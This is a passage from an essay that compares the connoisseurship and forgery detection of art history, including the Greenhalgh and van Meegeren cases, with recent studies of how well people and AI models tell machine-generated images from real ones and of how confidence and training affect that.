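Syson's answer describes something common in the Renaissance, when workshops often sold pictures under the master's name that assistants had largely painted. Brown lists six degrees of the master's share, from pictures he painted entirely to pictures the workshop painted unsupervised. In between, he might plan the picture and paint key parts such as the faces, while assistants did enough of the rest for their own style to be conspicuous. Ordinary workshop practice can therefore put an excellent head and a mediocre hand in the same picture. Skill can also be uneven because a pupil is better than the master. In Verrocchio's *Baptism of Christ*, one angel stands out because the young Leonardo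 painted it.

Art historians have long taken uneven skill within a painting as a sign that several people worked on it. Uneven skill in a film poster, textbook or scientific paper today may have the same explanation. It can also appear when one person uses an image generator for the background and paints the figure by hand. In that case, there is no single answer to whether a human or a machine made the whole picture.

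Experts can be wrong even about painters whose work they know intimately. Brown repeats a story from the sixteenth-century biographer Giorgio Vasari about Raphael's portrait of Pope Leo X. Giulio Romano, who had helped paint it, mistook Andrea del Sarto's copy for the original and talked about his own work on it. Vasari convinced him of his mistake only by showing him a mark on the back, which the people behind the deception had put there to tell the copy from the original.

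### What exposed real forgeries

Forgery cases are a good test of how much a careless detail can show by itself, because investigators usually also examined the materials and provenance, and sometimes obtained a confession.

Careless details were especially important in exposing Shaun Greenhalgh, a self-taught forger from Bolton in northern England, whose elderly parents helped to sell his work. In 2005 the family offered the British Museum stone reliefs that seemed to come from the palace of the Assyrian king Sennacherib, who reigned around 700 BC. Curators at first thought them promising. On closer study, they found that the horses' harness didn't match that on known Assyrian reliefs, and that the cuneiform inscription had a spelling mistake that a royal scribe was unlikely to make. The provenance was suspicious too, because the family had used the same story for an earlier sale. The museum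 took its suspicions to the police, who found tools and materials at the family's home, and Greenhalgh pleaded guilty.

Greenhalgh's relief is the closest parallel to a generated picture with garbled lettering. The carving was good enough to interest a major museum, but the inscription had spelling mistakes that a royal workshop would not have allowed, because Greenhalgh was better at copying the look of an inscription than at writing one. He was a very skilful human, so this kind of unevenness is not unique to machines.

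An earlier forgery by Greenhalgh, the *Amarna Princess*, had none of these problems. Bolton's museum took expert advice and paid about £440,000 for the headless Egyptian-style statuette in 2003. As evidence of its origin, the family supplied a genuine Victorian auction catalogue whose entries were vague enough to fit. The statuette had no harness or royal inscription for him to get wrong, and it stayed in the museum until the investigation of the reliefs led the police to it. Leaving out details protects a forger, just as, in Ilzo's account, vagueness protects a painter who doesn't know what a gate should look like.

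The fake tablets seized at Heathrow in 2019 were cruder. Border officers found them in metal trunks sent from Bahrain to a private address in Britain. The trunks held about 190 objects, mostly clay tablets with cuneiform writing, apparently from ancient Mesopotamia. Curators at the British Museum found some signs copied accurately, some upside down and some invented, in sequences that made no sense. The makers had also used one kind of clay for objects that supposedly came from many places and centuries, and had fired them evenly in a modern kiln. A specialist could have identified the fakes from either the writing or the clay and firing. But they were presumably meant for buyers who couldn't read cuneiform and wouldn't have noticed the errors in the writing.

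Details played almost no part in the exposure of Han van Meegeren, the most successful of these forgers. In 1937 Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Dutch painting, declared van Meegeren's *Supper at Emmaus* a masterpiece by Vermeer, and a museum in Rotterdam acquired it. A few dealers thought it was a fake, but their opinion had no effect. Van Meegeren had prepared for the checks experts made at the time. He painted on old canvases with pigments he ground himself, and he hardened the paint with a synthetic resin so that it would behave like paint three centuries old.

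In 1945 the Dutch authorities arrested Han van Meegeren because one of his "Vermeers" had reached the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, and selling a national treasure to the enemy was a grave crime. To escape that charge, he confessed that he had painted it himself, and he painted another in custody to prove it. His confession showed investigators where to look, and a commission of experts confirmed it by finding a resin that did not exist in Vermeer's time. Brown calls such confessions unearned discoveries, and compares this one with that of Israel Rouchomovsky, the goldsmith who admitted to making the supposedly ancient Tiara of Saitaphernes.

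Brown observes that a physical test can often show that a work can't be by a given artist or from a given period, while style can show only that the attribution is improbable. A modern resin rules out Vermeer, but clumsy painting could be explained by a bad day, an assistant or a restorer. Errors in subject matter are sometimes nearly as conclusive as a physical test. Brown imagines a drawing in Leonardo's style that clearly shows a Stanley Steamer, an early steam-powered car.

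These famous cases probably exaggerate the power of small details. We know only about the forgeries that somebody caught, and a forger who makes obvious mistakes is easier to catch. The *Amarna Princess* and the van Meegerens suggest that better fakes can stay in museums until something other than the work exposes them, and nobody knows how many are still there. Studies of generated pictures have an advantage because the researchers know which pictures a machine made and can count the ones that viewers miss.

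### Why old forgeries become easier to see

Many people now wonder how van Meegeren's fake Vermeers deceived anyone, because the heavy-lidded faces remind them of 1930s film stars. The art historian Max Friedländer offered a general explanation in *On Art and Connoisseurship* (1942). Each generation sees different things in an old master. Somebody who forged a Donatello in 1870 put into it what people then admired in Donatello, so it looked right to buyers of the time. By 1930 taste had changed, and the sculpture looked like a product of 1870. Friedländer's advice was that forgeries should be sold soon after they are made.

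On this account, a forger leaves two kinds of trace. Some are personal habits, like Titian's thumb. Others come from the taste of the period, which neither the forger nor the experts of the day can easily notice because they share it. These period traces become easier to see over time, even if the experts' skill doesn't improve.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in *Languages of Art* (1968) that while experts counted the *Supper at Emmaus* as a Vermeer, they judged each new candidate against a group of Vermeers that already included a van Meegeren. The later forgeries looked plausible partly because they resembled the earlier one. After van Meegeren confessed, people could compare his pictures as a group with Vermeer's, and the difference became plain even to non-experts. Brown's warning that one false work opens the door to others describes the same mistake.

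Goodman used the case to argue that a difference we can't see today may still matter. If we know that one of two pictures is a forgery, we have a reason to study them closely, and the study may teach us to see what we now miss. His argument requires someone to sort the pictures correctly first. Closer study of a group that mixed originals and forgeries would only have made Bredius's mistaken view more detailed.

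Both arguments apply to generated pictures. The smooth faces and dramatic light of an older image generator may look ordinary while every advertisement has them, then look dated a few years later. People who look back will probably overestimate how easy the pictures were to spot, as visitors do with van Meegeren's forgeries. This hindsight helps a historian sort old pictures much more than it helps an editor judge a new one.

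### What carries over to generators

The strongest part of the analogy is Morelli's distrust of the general impression. Tuning improves that impression more than anything else in a generated picture, so a viewer who relies on it makes the mistake Morelli saw in the gallery catalogues of his day. Raters give less attention to small details, as copyists did to fingernails.

Generators also have habits that their users didn't ask for. Image generators give almost everyone an attractive face, and language models have typographic habits such as using em dashes. Beazley's work suggests that such habits are better evidence in combination. Many people use em dashes and many painters flatter their sitters, but one person's work would seldom show several unrelated habits of the same generator by chance.

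Titian drew the thumb in much the same way for years, so the fault identified him. A generator's faults vary more. It may draw a sixth finger in one picture, fuse two fingers in the next and get the third hand right. Its mistakes recur in the same place, but sometimes they share only a general kind. Greenhalgh's misspelt inscription is a better comparison than Morelli's ears, since both the forger and the generator could reproduce how a thing looked without the knowledge needed to get it right. But Greenhalgh was human, so such a mistake can't separate machines from forgers, or from honest people copying something they don't understand.

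An image generator also has no single style of its own. Morelli limited his method to artists who had one and dismissed imitators as nonentities. A generator will imitate a Dutch interior or a child's crayon drawing on request. A person may then choose the best of fifty results, a practice called curation, and repaint the fingers. The result resembles a workshop picture, and in Brown's terms one would have to ask who did which parts.

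The comparison group is also different. A connoisseur deciding between Titian and two of his followers needs a detail that those two didn't use. Someone asking whether a machine made a picture has to allow for every human artist who might have made it, including beginners, hurried professionals, surrealists and people with unusual training. The same detail can be excellent evidence in the first case and nearly worthless in the second. Brown also notes that vagueness and inconsistency are common in human pictures and often don't harm them, so an impossible shadow is weaker evidence than it seems.

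Reference sets were the great difficulty for Ryan and for Leonardo scholars, but they are easy to make for generators. Anyone with access to a generator can make thousands of pictures in an afternoon and be certain who made them, which no student of Giorgione could. However, the set describes one version of one generator, and companies replace their generators every few months. Morelli could still use the way Titian painted thumbs three centuries after Titian's death because Titian could no longer change it. Developers can read the same lists of telltale details as everyone else and correct those details in the next version.

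## How well do people pick out machine-made images, and by which clues?

In experiments since 2024, people's average accuracy at telling human-made pictures from machine-made ones has ranged from 54%, barely better than guessing, to 85%. Accuracy probably varied mainly because the studies differed in the generators they used, how researchers chose the pictures, and who viewed them. Extra fingers and garbled signs gave many pictures away, but researchers often removed the worst cases before the test. Accurate viewers also used clues that have little to do with carelessness, such as overly smooth skin.

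### Two art tests from 2024

Alexander deliberately left the easiest clues out of his test on Astral Codex Ten. He rejected AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, and most AI pictures in the "house style" of OpenAI's DALL-E, which he thought everyone recognised. He also avoided human pictures of kinds that generators could rarely manage, such as wrestlers in tangled poses. The median score of 60% therefore shows how well people did on subtler differences of style and quality. It is a much weaker guide to how well they could spot the AI pictures they met online at the time, many of which had the faults he had screened out.

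In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the full file of 11,123 responses. Participants judged 58% of machine-made images to be AI, but also 37% of human-made ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.6, so a typical participant's verdict of "AI" was weak evidence.

Many participants judged by style, although Alexander had warned them not to. He estimated that if half the pictures in each style were human, participants would call 75% of the nineteenth-century pictures human but only 31% of the digital art. Gauguin's *Entrance to the Village of Osny* was the only Impressionist picture made by a human, and it was also the only one they judged to be machine-made.

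People also tended to think that a person had made the picture they liked best. Chen and colleagues found that participants judged their own favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made 55% of the time. The effect was about equally strong for AI and human pictures. People who are moved by a picture may infer that somebody with feelings made it. But participants named their favourite after judging all the pictures, so the belief that a person made it may have come first and increased their enjoyment. Liking a picture did not help participants identify its maker, since 56% of the favourites were AI pictures.

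"Ancient Gate", the ruined gateway that Ilzo criticised, was easy to identify as machine-made. Among participants who didn't choose it as their favourite, only 9% thought a human had made it. Some may have noticed the mismatched columns, but others probably reacted to its digital fantasy style, which they tended to associate with AI.

Professional artists averaged 66%, and those who also hated AI art averaged 68%. Five participants got 49 of the 50 pictures right. Someone with a 60% chance on each picture would score that high about once in 3.6 billion attempts, so luck can't explain it. These five were either exceptionally good at telling the pictures apart or already knew many of them.

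Ha, Passananti and colleagues, in *Organic or Diffused* (2024), studied expertise more systematically. Fifty-three artists gave them 280 of their own works in seven styles, including anime, watercolour and oil painting. The researchers used software to caption some of these works and gave the captions to five generators, which produced 350 pictures on similar subjects. Each participant judged twenty pictures, and the researchers left "not sure" answers out of the scores.

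The 177 crowdworkers, nearly all non-artists, scored 59%. The 3,803 professional artists who volunteered through social media and passed the attention checks scored 75%. Thirteen artists with experience identifying AI pictures scored 83%.

The experts caught 85% of the AI pictures, compared with 75% for the other artists, but they wrongly accused human works nearly as often, 21% of the time compared with 24%. These estimates are rough, since only thirteen people judged twenty pictures each. Experts misjudged one human painting, of a moonlit bedroom, because the shadow of a window latch didn't quite line up with the latch. They took this for a machine's inconsistency, but the artist had been careless.

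### Tests with photographs

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, which ran on a public website in 2024. In its main phase, 37,568 people judged pictures from a set of 149 real photographs and 450 AI pictures made with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion to look like photographs. The researchers chose the AI pictures from more than 3,000 they had generated, keeping those that didn't look artificial at first glance.

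Participants recognised 76% of the AI pictures and 74% of the photographs, not counting 68 AI pictures and 4 photographs that more than 90% of viewers had got right. Among people who judged at least ten pictures, 34% got nine or ten of their first ten right, which only 1% would do by guessing. So the generators of early 2024 could fool people often, but not reliably. About two viewers in three mistook the hardest AI picture for a photograph, and almost nobody mistook the easiest for one.

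Viewers did much worse in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025). Pavão took 60 real pictures of men and women from a public collection and gave their captions to Midjourney v7. He ran each prompt several times and chose the most realistic result. The 165 participants averaged 54% accuracy, recognising 52% of the AI pictures and 56% of the real ones. Accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 26% to 87%.

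*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that people told AI portraits from real ones with an average accuracy of 85.2%. Its 1,664 participants, aged 20 to 69, each judged twenty portraits, half of them real. To make each AI portrait, the researchers showed a real one to ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3, had it write a prompt for recreating the picture, and then had the same system generate a portrait from that prompt. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), used nearly the same responses and found that people were about equally accurate on AI portraits (84.7%) and real ones (85.7%).

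In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) studied the pictures people submit in everyday legal disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food, broken electronics and receipts. They matched 200 authentic photographs with 1,200 AI versions made by six generators. The 136 participants, who were not recruited for special training, had an accuracy of 64.8%. They caught 65.4% of the AI pictures and mistook 35.8% of the real ones for AI.

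Detection rates varied widely by generator. Participants identified as machine-made 93.0% of the pictures by Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus and 83.1% of those by Tencent's Hunyuan-Image-3.0, but only 51.0% of those by Flux-2-Max and 48.5% of those by Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

Participants did slightly better than chance at spotting images from Flux-2-Max and Gemini-3-Pro-Image, although Tan and colleagues describe the results as indistinguishable from chance. Participants called 35.8% of the real pictures synthetic, so guessing at that rate would have caught about 36% of the AI ones. They caught 48.5%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, so a "synthetic" judgment is very weak evidence that a picture is AI-made.

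### Why do the scores differ so much?

The table gives the hit rate and false-positive rate for each group.

| Viewers and pictures | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão: people in selected Midjourney pictures | 52% | 44% | 1.2 |
| Ha and colleagues: crowdworkers, art | 59% | 41% | 1.5 |
| Chen and colleagues: Alexander's art test | 58% | 37% | 1.6 |
| Tan and colleagues: legal evidence | 65% | 36% | 1.8 |
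| Kamali and colleagues: photographs of people | 76% | 26% | 2.9 |
| Ha and colleagues: professional artists, art | 75% | 24% | 3.2 |
| Ha and colleagues: experts, art | 85% | 21% | 4.1 |
| Kim and Kim: portraits | 85% | 14% | 5.9 |

Viewers found Kim and Kim's July 2025 portraits easier to judge than Kamali and colleagues' pictures, which were more than a year older. The two experiments used different pictures and viewers, so the difference between the rows doesn't necessarily mean that people have become better at spotting AI pictures.

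Much of the variation in hit rates comes from the generator. Tan and colleagues showed viewers pictures from six generators under the same conditions. All six were among the leading ones at about the end of 2025, but hit rates differed by more than 44 percentage points. Ha and colleagues found smaller differences between the 2024 generators. Crowdworkers caught 68% of the pictures by Stable Diffusion XL and exactly half of those by Midjourney v6. An average hit rate for "AI pictures" therefore depends heavily on which generators the researchers included. It also goes out of date quickly, and viewers may well do worse on generators released since these tests.

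Selecting the best AI pictures also makes them harder to recognise. Kamali and colleagues took 39 of the pictures they had selected and generated at least eleven more from each prompt. The selected pictures were harder to recognise than 84% of the new ones. Viewers recognised one selected picture 37% of the time, and twelve others from the same prompt between 42% and 83% of the time. People who post the best of a dozen attempts are therefore showing a generator's most convincing work, which is also what Pavão's experiment tested.

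Pictures from the strongest generators may now go undetected even when no one selects the best ones. Tan and colleagues used the first complete picture from every prompt, and viewers still failed to identify about half of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image as machine-made.

The subject of an image matters because some subjects give a generator more chances to make a mistake. Kamali and colleagues found that viewers recognised 72.7% of AI portraits and 77.2% of full-length pictures of one person. A portrait often has a blurred background and a simple pose, with no feet, tools or strangers' arms to get wrong. Many real portraits are also retouched, so they look artificial too. But viewers recognised only 73.4% of unposed group pictures, hardly more than portraits, although the group pictures were the most complicated scenes. In art, Ha and colleagues found that professional artists scored 82% on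 cartoons but only 66% on oil and acrylic paintings.

More time helps too, but only one of the experiments tested this properly. Kamali and colleagues showed each picture for a randomly chosen length of time. Viewers recognised 72% of AI pictures after one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty. Because the times were random, the extra time must have caused the improvement.

When viewers choose their own pace, slower answers can be more or less accurate than faster ones. In Pavão's experiment, slower answers were more often right. Tan and colleagues found the opposite, with 72.0% accuracy in the fastest fifth of answers and 60.6% in the slowest fifth. People probably answered quickly when something gave the picture away and took longer when they couldn't decide.

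In Kim and Kim's study, people on computers scored slightly higher than people on phones, by 3.65 percentage points. A small screen would hide fine texture, and participants couldn't zoom in, as was also the case in Tan and colleagues' experiment. But Kim and Kim's participants chose their own device, so the computer users may have differed in other ways.

Age mattered far more. Kim, Kim and colleagues report that accuracy on the same portraits was 88.5% for people in their twenties and 65.9% for those in their sixties. Most participants were under 40 and had found the test through online communities and social media, so the average of 85% is probably too high for the population as a whole. Participants had also judged four practice portraits and learned the answers, which may have raised their scores. Even brief training can help, and *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence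 Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a half-hour session did.

All of these viewers knew that some of the pictures were AI-generated. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum where people examine suspicious pictures together, notes that experiments typically use fixed sets of pictures and ask people directly to judge them. Someone scrolling through a news feed has less reason to look for a sixth finger, and often looks at a picture for only a second or so.

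### Which clues helped?

Kamali and colleagues sorted the faults of AI photographs into five classes.

- Anatomical faults include extra fingers, very long necks and merged bodies.
- Stylistic faults include waxy skin and an overly cinematic look.
- Functional faults are objects that couldn't work, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that melts into a jacket. Garbled text also belongs here.
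- Violations of physics include shadows that fall in different directions and reflections that don't match.
- Sociocultural faults are scenes that would be very unlikely in a given society, such as mourners in bathing suits.

Most of these faults are careless details, but a waxy or cinematic look is closer to excessive polish. An extra finger is stronger evidence in a photograph than in a painting, because a painter can get a hand wrong, while a camera records the fingers that are there. To judge a photograph, we therefore need to know what cameras and ordinary editing can produce, and the photographer's skill hardly matters.

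Viewers seem to have looked at bodies first. About 61% of their comments mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned functional faults. Yet in the 218 pictures that fewer than 80% of viewers had got right, the researchers found functional faults in 59% and anatomical faults in 51%. The comparison isn't exact because an AI model sorted the comments, which also covered easier pictures, where bad hands may have been more common. Still, it suggests that many people missed faults in objects.

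Functional faults also took longest to see. When viewing time increased from one second to unlimited, accuracy rose by 18 percentage points on pictures with functional faults, compared with 11 on pictures with anatomical or stylistic faults. Functional faults were often away from the main subject, and viewers needed to know how the object should look. One picture of a tennis player had no obvious fault in the body or the style, but the racket was lopsided and its strings were loose. Only 54% of viewers recognised the picture as AI-generated.

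Professional artists in Ha and colleagues' study looked mainly for inconsistency when judging the styles they found easiest. The clues they mentioned most often in anime pictures were hands, hair, eyes, lines and details, and in fantasy art they noticed armour that should have been symmetrical but wasn't. Ilzo described this kind of fault.

The experts also used a different set of clues, based on how people make pictures. One sketch had lines that seemed to mix pencil and charcoal, and a loosely painted oil landscape had a perfectly round, clean moon. A watercolour of an animal had white quills over darker paint. Watercolour is transparent, so painters normally leave the paper bare for white, though some add opaque white afterwards. Like the modern resin in van Meegeren's forged Vermeers, these faults suggest that the picture wasn't made the way it seems to have been, rather than that the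 artist's hand slipped.

The experts' 83% score is better evidence of their skill than their explanations are, because the score came from pictures whose origin they didn't know. For the explanations, the researchers chose the six AI pictures that most often fooled the other artists and asked the experts what they would use to identify them as AI. People who know that a picture is AI-made can usually find something wrong with it, and some human pictures would surely have yielded similar faults.

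To check which clues went with accuracy, Kim and Kim asked participants after the test to tick the clues they had used, then compared their scores, adjusting for age, sex and the other clues. Among phone users, those who ticked texture scored 4.0 percentage points higher, and those who ticked a painting-like appearance scored 2.4 points higher. No clue was reliably linked to scores among the much smaller group of computer users.

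In the follow-up by Kim, Kim and colleagues, only one of nine visual clues, texture, was still associated with higher accuracy. People who said they had checked the eyes or looked for abnormal text tended to score lower. Odd pupils and reflections had been signs of earlier generated faces, so these viewers may have been looking for faults that newer generators rarely produced.

Texture is a general quality of a portrait's surface, so the useful clue in these portraits was closer to the excessive smoothness that Goree described than to uneven skill. But it gave only a small advantage, much smaller than the gap of over 22 points between people in their twenties and people in their sixties.

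The clue people report isn't always the one they used. Kim, Kim and colleagues showed this with AI models that judged the same portraits and gave reasons. About half of the reasons mentioned excessive smoothness. When models mentioned it, they were 24 points more accurate than usual on AI portraits but 78 points less accurate on real ones. In most cases, they had decided that the picture was AI and then described it as too smooth. Some of the people who ticked "texture" may have done the same, though this wouldn't explain why they scored higher overall.

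The best of these models did better than people. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, released in July 2026, scored 92.8%, while people in their twenties scored 88.5%. The portraits therefore contained evidence that many viewers missed, though people may not be able to learn to see it.

Viewers of Tan and colleagues' legal evidence also drew clues from their knowledge of daily life. One participant, shown a picture of burnt toast on a plate beside freshly diced tomatoes, objected that nobody would serve them together. Four AI models judged the same picture real with high confidence. The toast and tomatoes looked natural, but the situation was implausible. About one in five human explanations appealed to this kind of everyday experience, and a similar share to a feeling that the person couldn't explain.

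Receipts show how a search for careless details can go wrong. Participants judged 51.3% of the real receipts to be synthetic, more than in any other category, although they also caught 71% of the fake ones. Fake receipts were therefore only about 1.4 times as likely as real ones to be called synthetic, a lower ratio than for the test as a whole, so participants caught the fakes largely because they suspected all receipts. Their reasons included creases that didn't join up, paper that wasn't a neat rectangle and unevenly aligned text. But thermal paper creases and warps, and cheap printers misalign text. Tan and colleagues conclude that telling people to watch for odd lettering wouldn't help, because they already do. People would need to learn which imperfections real photographs have.

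## Do people know how well they do, and can they be trained?

People often misjudge how good they are at spotting AI pictures. In some experiments the most confident people did worst, while in others confidence predicted accuracy fairly well. Training can help. People improved most when they learned to notice faces that were too regular, and much less when they were taught to look for mistakes.

Calibration is how closely a judge's confidence matches the judge's actual accuracy. If a woman judges twenty portraits and says each time that she is 80% sure, she is well calibrated if she gets sixteen right. If she gets twelve right, her accuracy is 60% and she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If she gets all twenty right, she is underconfident by 20 points. An editor who hears "I'm 90% sure this is AI" can take the figure at face value only if the speaker is right about nine times in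 ten when saying so. Calibration also matters when people judge their own work. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that two people may produce identical results with AI help but differ greatly in how well they notice errors in them.

A well-calibrated judge may still be unable to tell which of her answers to trust. If she says she is 60% sure about every picture and gets 60% right, her calibration is perfect, but her confidence doesn't separate her right answers from her wrong ones. To do that, it has to be higher when she is right than when she is wrong.

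Overconfidence may also affect what people share. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), participants distinguished AI-generated videos from human-made ones with 62.5% accuracy, and overconfidence was associated with the intention to share them.

### Experiments in which confidence misled people

Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, tested whether people know when they are wrong about AI faces. They showed 124 White Americans 100 White faces each and asked them to judge whether each face was real or AI-generated and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Half the faces were photographs, and half came from StyleGAN2, a 2020 face generator trained by pitting a neural network that made faces against another that tried to tell them from photographs. The researchers who assembled the set had screened out faces with obvious flaws.

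Participants judged 66% of the AI faces to be human, but only 51% of the real ones. A verdict of "AI" therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 0.7, which made it weak evidence that the face was real. Miller and colleagues think this happened because generated faces look average, and people find average faces familiar and take them for real. The effect may depend on the training pictures, about 69% of which showed White people. In Miller and colleagues' reanalysis of an earlier experiment, people judged non-White AI faces human about as often as non-White real ones.

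Participants who made more errors on AI faces tended to be more confident, with a correlation of 0.39. On real faces, the more confident participants made fewer errors. Both results could occur if confident people answer "human" more often, since this would help them on real faces and hurt them on AI ones. But that can't be the whole explanation. Miller and colleagues also calculated a measure of insight that allows for some people being bolder than others, and 59% of participants had a negative value, meaning that their confidence tended to be misplaced.

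In a further test published in 2026, researchers at UNSW Sydney and the Australian National University (ANU) recruited 36 super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, and 89 others, and again removed pictures with obvious flaws. According to Dolan (2026), in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, the super-recognisers did only slightly better, identifying 57.3% of 200 faces correctly, while the other participants identified 50.7%, hardly better than guessing. Some ordinary participants outscored super-recognisers.

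Participants were consistently confident that they could spot an AI face, even when their scores didn't justify it, according to ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026). Super-recognisers tended to be right when they felt sure, but for everyone else confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Researcher Amy Dawel thinks many people base their confidence on pictures from ChatGPT or DALL-E, which she considers less realistic than the best AI faces. The researchers also blame outdated clues. Early AI faces often had distorted teeth, or glasses that merged into the skin, and people who learned to look for such faults may feel sure a face is real because it has none.

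The super-recognisers seem to have used a different clue, which was how average a face looked. Psychologists picture faces on a map called face-space, with average faces near the centre and distinctive ones further out. The researchers used face-recognition software to place the faces on such a map, and the AI faces lay closer to the centre than the real ones. Super-recognisers tended to call central faces AI. Ordinary participants tended to assume that older-looking faces were real, which misled them.

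Even a small advantage grows when several people vote. If eight people each had a 57.3% chance of being right and erred independently, their majority verdict would be right about 66% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. Eight people with a 50.7% chance would reach only about 52%. In the researchers' simulation, pooling the answers of eight super-recognisers improved accuracy significantly, while pooling the others' answers did not improve it.

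### Experiments in which confidence was a useful guide

Other recent experiments found that confident people did do better. Kim and colleagues reanalysed 1,667 people's judgements of portraits, which were right 85% of the time on average. Participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale after the test. The rank correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.38, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two orderings agree exactly. Kim and Kim had reported correlations of 0.41 for phone users and 0.27 for computer users. Part of the link comes from age, since older phone users were both less confident and less accurate. But among phone users, confidence still predicted accuracy after allowing for age.

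A confidence rating for each picture can be more informative than one for the whole test. Tan and colleagues asked viewers to rate their confidence from 1 to 7 with every verdict on pictures of the kind people submit in legal disputes. Accuracy rose from about 30% at confidence 2 to 82% at confidence 7.

Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, found no significant relation between confidence and accuracy. Their 54 participants classified about 65% of the faces correctly and reported moderate confidence. A sample this small could easily miss a weak correlation, though it would probably have detected one as large as 0.38. The researchers also cropped the faces to grey ovals without hair, which removed many of the surroundings and colours that people might use.

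The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the pictures differed in how many clues viewers could read correctly. Most people in Kim and colleagues' data could see something useful in the portraits, and those who saw it clearly had good reason to be confident. Miller and colleagues' participants responded to real differences but drew the wrong conclusion from them, so a stronger impression could make them more confident in a wrong answer.

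People can also be overconfident on average even when the more confident among them are more accurate. Suppose three people take a test:

| Person | Average confidence | Actual accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75% | 55% | 20 points |
| Ben | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| Chloe | 95% | 75% | 20 points |

Suppose three people differ in accuracy, and each is overconfident by 20 points. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy is a perfect 1, because the surer person is always more accurate. A correlation depends on how people compare with one another, so it stays the same if everyone's confidence rises by the same amount. Kim and colleagues' correlation therefore can't show whether people were overconfident. Their scale can't either, since "4 out of 5" doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy.

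Tan and colleagues found that accuracy rose with confidence, but the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 20 percentage points. They describe human confidence as well calibrated, which seems generous for a gap of that size. A reader could use such confidence ratings to rank pictures by how suspicious they are, but not as probabilities.

### How AI models compare with people

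Kim and colleagues also asked the 19 AI models in their comparison to rate their confidence in each verdict from 0 to 100. The best of these models outscored people in their twenties. The paper's title says that the models have not overtaken people's "calibration", but there the word refers to the balance between answering "real" and answering "AI", not to confidence.

People did about equally well on real and AI portraits at every age. Few models were nearly as balanced. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 correctly labeled all 132 AI portraits but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI, so its "AI" labels had a likelihood ratio of about 4.4, compared with 5.9 for people. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, the most accurate model, missed about 13% of the AI portraits but called only one of the 66 real photographs AI. Claude-opus-4.8, an older model, called most of the real photographs AI.

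The newest models in the comparison were well calibrated in the usual sense. Most of the 14 models that Kim and colleagues tested in June 2026 were overconfident. The worst, llama-4-maverick, averaged 87.5% confidence and 58.3% accuracy. Like most of the June models, it was also nearly as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Among the five released by July, gpt-5.6-sol's average confidence matched its accuracy to within 0.1 points, and claude-fable-5 was underconfident by 5.7. Both were 8 to 9 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

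These figures describe how a model's confidence varied from one portrait to the next, while the human correlation of 0.38 compares one person with another, so they can't show whether models or people are better at judging their own performance. The models' answers were also unstable. The researchers ran the test six times, each time first giving each model a different set of four labelled portraits as examples. On average, a model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits, though for some models much of this was random variation that would have occurred with the same examples. None of the models' written reasons expressed any doubt, whereas more than two in five people said they relied partly on feeling or intuition.

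### Teaching people to look for mistakes

The most obvious way to train people is to show them the faults that generators make. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested this on 664 people, including 283 super-recognisers, in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. The AI faces came from StyleGAN3.

The training took about five minutes. Participants saw six AI faces with the faults pointed out, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then judged ten practice faces, learning after each whether they were right, and saw the faulty faces again. Different people took the test with and without training, so the researchers did not directly measure anyone's improvement.

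When faces appeared one at a time, trained super-recognisers caught 64% of the AI faces, compared with 41% for untrained ones. Among ordinary participants, the figures were 51% with training and 31% without. People can catch more AI faces simply by accusing more faces of every kind. Gray and colleagues allowed for this and found that trained super-recognisers told the faces apart better than chance, but trained ordinary participants did not. The averages for trained ordinary participants imply that they also accused about half of the real faces, so their accusations were no evidence that a face was AI-made. Training still helped, because untrained ordinary participants did worse than chance, judging AI faces to be human more often than they did real faces.

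In another test, participants saw a real face beside an AI face and had to pick the AI one. Guessing gives 50% on average, and participants can't improve their scores just by becoming more suspicious. Super-recognisers scored 54% without training and 64% with it, while ordinary participants scored 42% without training and 48% with it.

The training on errors helped super-recognisers and ordinary people by about the same amount. If super-recognisers owed their advantage to noticing errors, it should have helped them less. Gray and colleagues conclude that super-recognisers were using some other clue, which fits the Australian finding about averageness.

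Rehman, Meier and colleagues (*Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, 2025) ran a better controlled trial with a longer lesson. All 184 participants judged 16 faces, then 16 more. In between, one group learned to inspect the ears, eyes, lower face, forehead and hair in turn and to look for faults such as unnatural skin and mismatched earrings. The other group had a five-minute coffee break.

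After the lesson, the trained group caught 79% of the AI faces, up from 57%. But they also wrongly labeled 37% of the real faces as AI, up from 22%. Total accuracy rose from 67.4% to 71.1%, and the difference from the untrained group was not statistically significant. The likelihood ratio of an AI label fell from about 2.6 to 2.1. The lesson made people more suspicious, which would suit someone who badly wanted to avoid missing a fake, but a teacher or editor who acted on the resulting judgments would make more false accusations.

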